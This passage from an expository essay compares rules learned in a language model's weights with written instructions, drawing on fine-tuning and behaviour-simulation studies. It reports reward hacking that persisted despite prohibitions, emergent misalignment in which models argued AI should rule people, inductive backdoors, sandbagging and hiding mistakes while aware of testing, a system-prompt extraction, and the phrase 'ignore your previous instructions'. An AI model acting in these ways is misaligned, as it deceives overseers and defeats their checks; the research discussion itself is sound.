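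Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a small experiment on this conflict between training and instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which normally refuses harmful requests, to accept them. Then they gave the original and the fine-tuned model system prompts with instructions to refuse or accept. The table shows how often each model accepted.

| Model | No system prompt | Instruction to refuse | Instruction to accept |
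|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100.0% | 26.2% | 100.0% |

Training and instruction conflict in two of these cells, and the instruction usually prevailed in both. The original model accepted 76.1 per cent of harmful requests despite its training, and the fine-tuned model refused 73.8 per cent despite its own. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the remaining cases, which show that an instruction constrains a model's default behaviour without fully overriding it. That conclusion is fair, but much weaker than the claim that trained behaviour takes precedence.

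Qwen3-4B had learned to refuse before fine-tuning trained it to accept, so the instruction to refuse may have worked partly by reviving that earlier behavior. The model is also small, and a larger one might give instructions more or less weight.

Other trained behaviour is harder to override with instructions. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Models that had learned this through reinforcement learning kept doing it even when system prompts prohibited it. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, has also kept to its trained choices after researchers changed the instructions.

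The goblin case confirms that GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures was in the weights, but it doesn't show how well the ban works. LMArena ran the model without the ban and confirmed that it used words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*. Measuring the ban's effect would require giving the same model the same requests with and without it.

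It may be more useful to think of training and instruction as two pushes on the log-odds of an answer. As a simplification, suppose that fine-tuning adds 6 to the log-odds of accepting a request and a prompt subtracts 7. If the log-odds started at zero, they end at −1, and the model accepts about 27 per cent of the time. A stronger prompt or a shorter period of training would change the result. On this view, the outcome depends on the size of each push for a particular rule in a particular model, so neither training nor instruction takes precedence in general. Reinforcement learning that rewards the same trick thousands of times may give a larger push than any prompt can reverse.

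### What a set of examples teaches

An instruction not to mention goblins at least identifies the topic to avoid. But training examples leave the scope of a behaviour unspecified, and models often extend the behaviour in ways the developers did not intend.

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that argued AI should rule over people. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

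Betley and colleagues then kept the same flawed code in the answers but changed the requests, so that users said they wanted insecure code for a lesson on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

The answers in the first set of examples fit both "write code with security holes" and "harm the user without telling them". The second rule applies to questions about any subject. It doesn't fit the lesson examples, because giving users the flawed code they asked for helps them. So one sentence in the request could change which rule the model acquired.

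A further possible reason is that training pushes less on answers the model is already likely to give. The push on an answer's log-odds is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If a model gives insecure code a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary request, the push is 0.9. If an explicit request for insecure code raises the probability to 0.8, the push is only 0.2, so training changes the weights less. Some developers now use this effect deliberately, in a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use.

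In December 2025, another group that included Betley reported similarly surprising results in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. When they fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and listed the telegraph among recent inventions. Another experiment's training examples gave 90 harmless personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner, which together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model took on his persona, although the examples never named him. The models in *Connecting the Dots* had identified an unnamed city in much the same way, from distances that fitted only one place.

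In 2025 Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that a few dozen narrow examples of bad advice in the context could also make models give harmful answers on other subjects, without any change to the weights. In both cases the model learns from examples, which can fit more than one rule whether they appear in training or in the context. A written rule leaves less room for interpretation, though it still has unclear cases, such as whether Hart's ban on vehicles in a park covers toy cars.

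Spreading does follow some regularities. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. They converted each rate with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. After this conversion, the rates fell close to a straight line:

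Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31 per cent of the time. If training raised the medical rate to 97.7 per cent, the home-repair rate would rise to 69 per cent.

The line was roughly the same for Qwen, Llama and other models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. Fitted to all the models together, it explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in each of 14 pairs of topics. Predictions for models left out of the fit were less accurate, typically explaining 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice. The slope also differed for some models. For one pair of topics, it was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

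Adjusting most of the usual training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour the examples were meant to teach. Training only a few layers did change the slope. For medical and home-repair advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A developer can therefore limit the spread of unsafe advice somewhat, though far less precisely than by writing "only in medical questions". Sycophancy, which they also tested, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, with roughly the same rate on other subjects as on the trained one.

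The system prompt used in training also affects how widely a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues taught models four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. They measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts appeared mainly under the prompt used in training. The more a prompt's average activations differed from those under the model's default prompt, the narrower the habit tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

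They then restored the original model's activations at particular tokens. For narrow habits, this had more effect at the system prompt's tokens, while for broad habits it had more effect at the tokens that open every answer. So a narrow habit is stored in the weights but still depends on text in the context, even when that text doesn't state the habit.

### Drawing conclusions from a rule

A rule is more useful to an agent that can combine it with other information. Suppose an agent knows that only Carol's staff may open the safe, and that Bob's manager is Carol. To decide whether Bob may open it, the agent has to infer that he is one of Carol's staff.

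Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw such conclusions from a set of statements, which they either put in the model's context or used to fine-tune it. Their first test used an existing dataset about fictional celebrities. The training text gave a name followed by a description, such as "the director of" an invented film. In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the right name from four.

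With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored almost perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, much worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This happened because the dataset also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, so those names had appeared as answers during training, and the fine-tuned model always preferred them. The low score therefore reflects a strong bias towards familiar answers, and the model may still have learned something about the right person.

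Other tests produced smaller differences. One used 100 made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, the model had to combine two statements, for example that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon. The model did better on both tests when the statements were in its context, but only modestly better on the comparisons.

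The researchers also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. Fine-tuned models could now reverse some of the statements they had learned, perhaps because related facts gave them another way to reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", for example, could associate eagles with birds through the wings. Putting the information in the context hardly helped on the hardest test, where the training text mentioned a category only once, to say what larger group it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else.

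Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close the gap between context and fine-tuning. They had a model read the training text in its context and write down what followed from it, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the larger set could use the conclusions the first model had already drawn, and they often did better than models that had the original text in their context.

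All these tests used one model from 2024 and mostly invented words, which Lampinen and colleagues admit may have made reasoning in context harder. The tests also covered facts rather than rules of conduct, apart from a preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, which gave similar results. They suggest that an agent can use a written rule more flexibly than a rule it learned by being trained on the same text. But fine-tuned models can sometimes draw far-reaching conclusions too, as the models that inferred Tokyo or Hitler from scattered clues did.

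### Moving a written rule into the weights

Using a model's conclusions as training data is one of several ways to move information from the context into the weights. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described a more direct way, called context distillation. They had a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt took up space in every context, so they trained a model to behave without it as the original model did with it.

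For each question q, the original model receives the prompt C and gives a probability p₀(x | C, q) to every possible continuation x. A copy with trainable weights θ receives only the question. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p₀(x | C, q) ln [ p₀(x | C, q) / p_θ(x | q) ]

The sum runs over the possible continuations, and D is zero when the two models give them the same probabilities. Suppose the original model, with the prompt, answers "no" 90 per cent of the time and "yes" 10 per cent, while the copy starts at 50 per cent for each. D is then about 0.37. If training brings the copy to 85 and 15 per cent, D falls to about 0.01. Askell and colleagues found that the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on their tests.

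In context distillation, the copy learns only how the prompt changes answers to the training questions. If the prompt contains a rule for medical emergencies but none of the questions involves one, training does not convey that rule. The method can also convey more than the developers intend. In subliminal learning, a crude form of context distillation, a prompt about loving cats affected a student model through lists of numbers.

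Zhao and colleagues used a similar method to make one system prompt act like another. They trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did under its default prompt. Habits they then taught it under the playful prompt spread more widely. For example, the narrowness of a sycophantic habit fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Some of the effect probably comes from additional training of any kind, because narrowness also fell to 16.9 when the first stage of training involved two other prompts and left the distance to the default almost unchanged.

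Leibo and colleagues compare this movement from text to weights with the consolidation of human memories. They draw on a theory in which the hippocampus records single events quickly and the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, which gradually trains the neocortex. An agent's stored memories and context correspond to the hippocampal system, its weights to the neocortex, and fine-tuning to the replay. Leibo and colleagues don't propose a particular training method, but they expect stored examples to remain useful where consolidation is difficult, such as for rare exceptions to a rule. Context distillation would probably fail in those cases too.

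Developers can fine-tune a routine into a model's weights, but *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (Wheeler and Jeunen, 2025) points out that language models have no mechanism for consolidating routines on their own. A customer-service model can read the same complaint about late deliveries every week without its weights changing. Fine-tuning it on each customer's history could make it worse at earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wheeler and Jeunen, who work for a software company, argue for adding separate memory modules. But developers routinely fine-tune models without ruining them, so forgetting is a manageable risk and doesn't prove that consolidation can't work.

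### Recalling the written rule

Context distillation trains a model on the behaviour that a text produces, so the model need not be able to repeat the text. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, also trains the model to recall the text and reason from it. The method has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety specification. It reasons about how the specification applies, then answers.
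2. Another model, which can also see the specification, scores the results, and the researchers keep the best ones.
3. They remove the specification from the context and fine-tune a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge with access to the specification considers good.

The resulting model can quote or paraphrase the policy in its reasoning without having it in the context. In one example, a user used a simple code to disguise a request for help with something illegal. The model decoded the request, recalled the policy on such requests and refused. Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

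Some rules are stored in the weights when a request arrives, and the model writes them into its context before it answers. There they can act as explicit routines, but changing the stored rules still requires new training. In October 2025, OpenAI took a different approach to content moderation with its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read the operator's policy afresh each time.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wrote a specification against covert behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test or hiding a mistake. They then used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini to reason from the specification. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The trained models also remarked more often that they might be being tested, and the researchers found that this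 awareness accounted for some of the improvement. A model can therefore cite a rule correctly in its reasoning and still behave well for another reason.

The clearest case of a long text held in the weights comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the model for its system prompt and noticed a reference to a section called "soul overview". When he repeated the request, the model kept producing nearly the same passages about Claude's character and values. He collected several versions, combined the parts that matched into a document thousands of words long, and published it.

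The extracted text would probably have varied more between attempts if the model had made it up. A few days later Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text came from "a real document" and that Anthropic "did train Claude on it". She added that the extracted versions were not always accurate, though most were quite faithful. In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer, revised version of the document as Claude's constitution.

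Storing a rule in the weights does not by itself prevent a model from stating it. Claude could recite much of the document because Anthropic had trained it on the text. In earlier experiments, models learned most of their trained habits from examples of behaviour, so they had no text to recite. A model trained on insecure code, for example, has to describe its behaviour in its own words.

Claude could also recite a document about its behaviour without being able to state its own routines. The document describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but training may have produced different behaviour. If a reader who doesn't know Claude couldn't use the document to predict Claude's responses to new requests, then reciting it accurately wouldn't describe how Claude behaves.

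### The habits that instructions rely on

Arguably, a model can follow an instruction only because of routines in its weights. If so, following an instruction also involves acting on implicit routines, although all these comparisons treat the two as alternatives. The Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" has every premise in writing and still doesn't draw the conclusion, which suggests that a stated rule has no effect unless the reader is already disposed to apply it.

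Early language models lacked these routines. When OpenAI asked the original GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it continued with similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable continuation, because lists of similar requests occur in text. After Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on people's ratings, which changed only its weights, it responded to the same instruction with an explanation.

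The conflict in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was therefore also between two effects of training. When the original Qwen3-4B accepted harmful requests because of its system prompt, its trained habit of obeying system prompts outweighed its trained habit of refusing. More training to obey system prompts would presumably have raised the 76.1 per cent figure, even with the same prompt.

Following an instruction also depends on habits held in the weights, but the two kinds of routine still differ. Those habits are general, and a model uses the same ones to follow a ban on mentioning goblins or a request to mention them. The written sentence contains what is specific to the rule, so a person can inspect it, edit one word or delete it. But the weights determine which sentences the model treats as instructions. Developers train models to follow a system prompt over a user's message and to ignore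 commands in web pages they read. If a model reads "ignore your previous instructions" on a web page and treats the line only as part of the page, although it is phrased as an order, it does so because of its training.

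## Does fine-tuning capture human habits that descriptions leave out?

Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as a way to give simulated people routines that their context doesn't state. If this works, a model fine-tuned on records of what people did should predict other people's behaviour better than the same model prompted with a written description. Several groups have compared the two methods since 2024, and fine-tuning usually predicts better. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model learned anything that can't be put into words, because the prompt may have left out something that one more sentence would have supplied.

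### Online shoppers

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to data collection. At each step, a model received the pages the customer had seen and the actions taken so far, and had to produce the next action, which could be clicking on something, typing a search or closing the window. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

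The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.9 per cent of actions right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 4.3 per cent right when prompted and 16.7 per cent after fine-tuning on other sessions. Its score rose to 17.3 per cent when the training data also included a reason for each action, invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a second dataset, from 51 shoppers, the fine-tuned Qwen got 35.1 per cent right, and GPT-4.1 got 21.3 per cent when prompted.

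The prompted models' errors suggest that they lacked some of the habits of real shoppers, who rarely used filters and searched 2.8 times per session on average. One shopper who had typed "tee conector" searched again for "tee connector", as the fine-tuned Qwen predicted, whereas Claude clicked on a product in the first results. The prompted models also bought things more often than real shoppers, who ended 86 per cent of sessions without a purchase. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because models are trained to complete tasks.

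The prompted models lacked these human habits, but a short instruction could state them: "Correct misspelt searches, rarely use filters, and usually leave without buying." The prompted models worked from the session's history, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain such an instruction would have recovered.

Another study of retail customers, *Large Behavior Model* (2026), found that the largest improvements came from better descriptions of each customer's behaviour rather than from larger models. Fine-tuning might still add something to a good description, but a bare prompt is evidently a weak baseline.

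### Answers to survey experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Each model received a participant's demographic details, the text the participant had read, and a question such as how worried they were about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7.

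The researchers used two measures. Accuracy is 100 per cent minus the average error, which is expressed as a percentage of the scale. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the overall pattern of real answers, so zero is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9% | 0.174 |
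| GPT-4o, prompted with five example answers | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning made the overall pattern of answers more realistic but the individual predictions worse. This can happen when a model learns how much people vary but nothing about any one of them. Suppose a quarter of people answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A model that always answers 4 is wrong by half a point on average. A model that gives the three answers in the right proportions, but assigns them to people at random, is wrong by three quarters of a point.

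Much of Qwen's gain therefore looks like better calibration, meaning that its probabilities came closer to the real frequencies of the answers. Some of this didn't need training on human data, since asking the untuned Qwen to reason before answering gave nearly three quarters of the improvement in distance.

Fine-tuning helped more when the test used new conditions from experiments the model had been trained on. For Llama 3 8B, the distance fell from 0.219 to as little as 0.063. But the training data already showed how people answered the same question after reading a different text. The model could have learned, for instance, that most people choose 6, which a researcher could also write in a prompt.

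### Centaur

The most ambitious of these models is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They collected Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. They trained adapters on Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. The adapters have 0.15 per cent as many weights as the original model.

Each text contains the experiment's instructions and one person's whole session, so the model predicts each choice after reading that person's earlier choices. Its score is the average of −ln p over people's actual choices, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. Training lowers this same quantity. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent, and 0.58 to 56 per cent. The researchers compared the model with untuned Llama and with formulas that psychologists had developed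 for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, experiments used in training | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the training experiments. Centaur also behaved much like people when it continued from only its own earlier choices, which is closer to what a simulated person has to do. On one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

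Calibration alone could produce a gain this large over Llama. If people choose an option 70 per cent of the time and a model assigns it a probability of 90 per cent, the model's average score is 0.76. Correcting the probability to 70 per cent lowers the score to 0.61, although the model has learned nothing new about which option people prefer. Calibration is much less likely to explain Centaur's lead over the psychologists' formulas, because Binz and colleagues fitted those formulas to the training participants' choices too.

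The formulas are explicit descriptions of behaviour, so Centaur's lead over them is a kind of articulability gap. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, describes an experiment in which the researchers managed to close this gap. Participants chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated good or bad. DeepSeek-R1 read the records and proposed a rule of choosing the product with more good ratings and, if they were tied, following the most reliable expert. The researchers scored the rule on a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for every adjustable number. Its score of 181.7 was better than those of the strategies considered in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

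They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had taken the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the rule with a blend, in which each product scores

σ × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

The reliability weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and σ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. The old rule always predicts B. In the blend, A scores 1 for any σ. B scores 1.375 if σ is 0.5 but 0.875 if σ is 0.9, so a person who trusts the best expert enough will lean towards A.

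The blend's misfit was 71.7, slightly lower than Centaur's. The researchers fitted the blend to each participant separately, using the same data in which they had noticed the pattern, so the score may slightly overstate how well it fits. Still, Centaur had captured a regularity that existing descriptions missed and that could be stated in one line of algebra.

### Told to press J

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the text that Centaur reads in the four tasks where it had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they kept only the participants' key presses. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice.

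That order is an explicit routine, and predicting what people usually press is an implicit one. The two conflict whenever the participant pressed a key other than J. A model that followed the order would give J nearly all the probability. If it gave J 99 per cent, each press of another key would add at least 4.6 to its log loss, compared with 0.69 for an even guess between two keys.

Centaur evidently did not obey the instruction. It still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' formulas on all four tasks, and on two of them it did better than untuned Llama did with the proper instructions. The same was true when Centaur was given no instructions at all. When only the key presses were left, it still beat the formulas on two tasks. It did best with the original text, so it still made some use of the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns instead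 of understanding the task.

The result with the order to press J is less decisive than it looks, because the rest of the text still recorded the participant's earlier choices, including keys other than J. Even a model that understood the order perfectly could reasonably predict from this record that the participant would keep ignoring it. Testing the participant's first choice, or following the order with a record of someone who obeyed it, would be more informative. Liu and Ding also compared Centaur only with untuned Llama given the original instructions, not the order to press J, so their comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model disregard the order.

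The results without any instructions are harder to explain away. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, people may tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate. When Xie and Zhu removed the choice history, Centaur did worse than the formulas on some tasks.

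People tend to repeat their responses, and formulas that describe how people respond to a task can easily omit this habit. In that sense, Centaur may have captured something that descriptions left out. But a psychologist could add the habit to most of the formulas as one more number, the extra probability of pressing the same key again.

Live Science asked the Centaur researchers about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told the site that results from four tasks don't refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof.

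Other critics object that Centaur proposes no mechanism, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This matters more for psychology than for someone who only wants simulated people to act realistically. A more damaging complaint for that purpose, which O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science*, is that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can, so it lacks one of the most familiar limits on human behaviour.

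### Two hours of interview

Descriptions work much better when they include more information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. A language model received a participant's transcript as context and had to answer as that person would.

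In the first version of the study, the simulations predicted survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as participants' first answers predicted their second ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that the right baseline for this figure is unclear, because knowing the usual answers to common questions is enough to score highly. A later revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes such a baseline. Always giving the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent of the participants' own consistency.

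| Model | What it knows about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | Demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | Interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | Interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Interview and surveys | 75.2% |
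| The participants, two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

For the fine-tuned Qwen, replacing demographics with the interview and surveys added 13 percentage points. Given the full description, Qwen scored 6.2 points higher with fine-tuning than without it. That gain may not come from unstated habits, because the training data included other participants' answers to the test questions, and Qwen could have learned from them how common each answer was.

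The interviews seem to help mainly because of the facts they contain. When a model condensed each transcript into bullet points, which removed the participant's own way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Facts about one subject can also suggest answers about another. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

In the economic games, by contrast, the fine-tuned Qwen predicted people's choices better than the prompted Opus did. Park and colleagues measured the average error in predicting each person's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen had an error of 0.24. Opus had an error of 0.27 when prompted with demographics and 0.29 when prompted with the interview and surveys, which was no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original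 ones by 0.21.

The fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so it had not learned individual habits. Its predictions were still closer to how people divided real money than predictions based on two hours of talk, which at first sight is what Vezhnevets and colleagues would expect. But predicting one well-chosen answer for everyone can be more accurate than predicting the average. If six people in ten give away half their money and the rest give nothing, predicting the average of 0.3 gives a mean error of 0.24, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.20. The prompted models were also too inclined to maximise their earnings, whereas the fine-tuned model was too generous.

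### Separating the explanations

A gain from fine-tuning may come from habits that nobody can state, from facts that nobody put in the prompt, or from better calibration. To tell these apart, researchers would have to use the same base model throughout and give the prompt every fair advantage:

1. Write the best description they can from the records used for fine-tuning, within a fixed length. It should include how common each action is. They should then look for cases that the fine-tuned model gets right and the description gets wrong, and revise the description, as Binz and colleagues did with the product ratings.
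2. Correct the prompted model's calibration. If it gives an option the log-odds L, replace them with a + bL, and choose a and b to fit the records. With a = 0 and b = 0.39, for example, a probability of 90 per cent becomes 70 per cent. Two numbers can't hold rules about particular situations.
3. Put examples of people's behaviour in the context, without any description, to see whether in-context learning closes a gap that the description could not.
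4. Fine-tune another copy on records in which each question's answers have been shuffled among the people who gave them. This copy can learn how common each answer is, but not who tends to give it.

All the versions should then predict the behaviour of new people in new situations. If the fine-tuned model beats the shuffled copy, it has learned something about how people differ. If it also beats the calibrated model with the best description, the gap might come from habits that can't be stated at that length, although a better description might still reduce it, as with the articulability gap.

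None of the studies above combined all these steps. For Lu and colleagues' shoppers, an easy first step would be to add to the prompt the sentence about spelling, filters and leaving, then run the untuned Qwen again.
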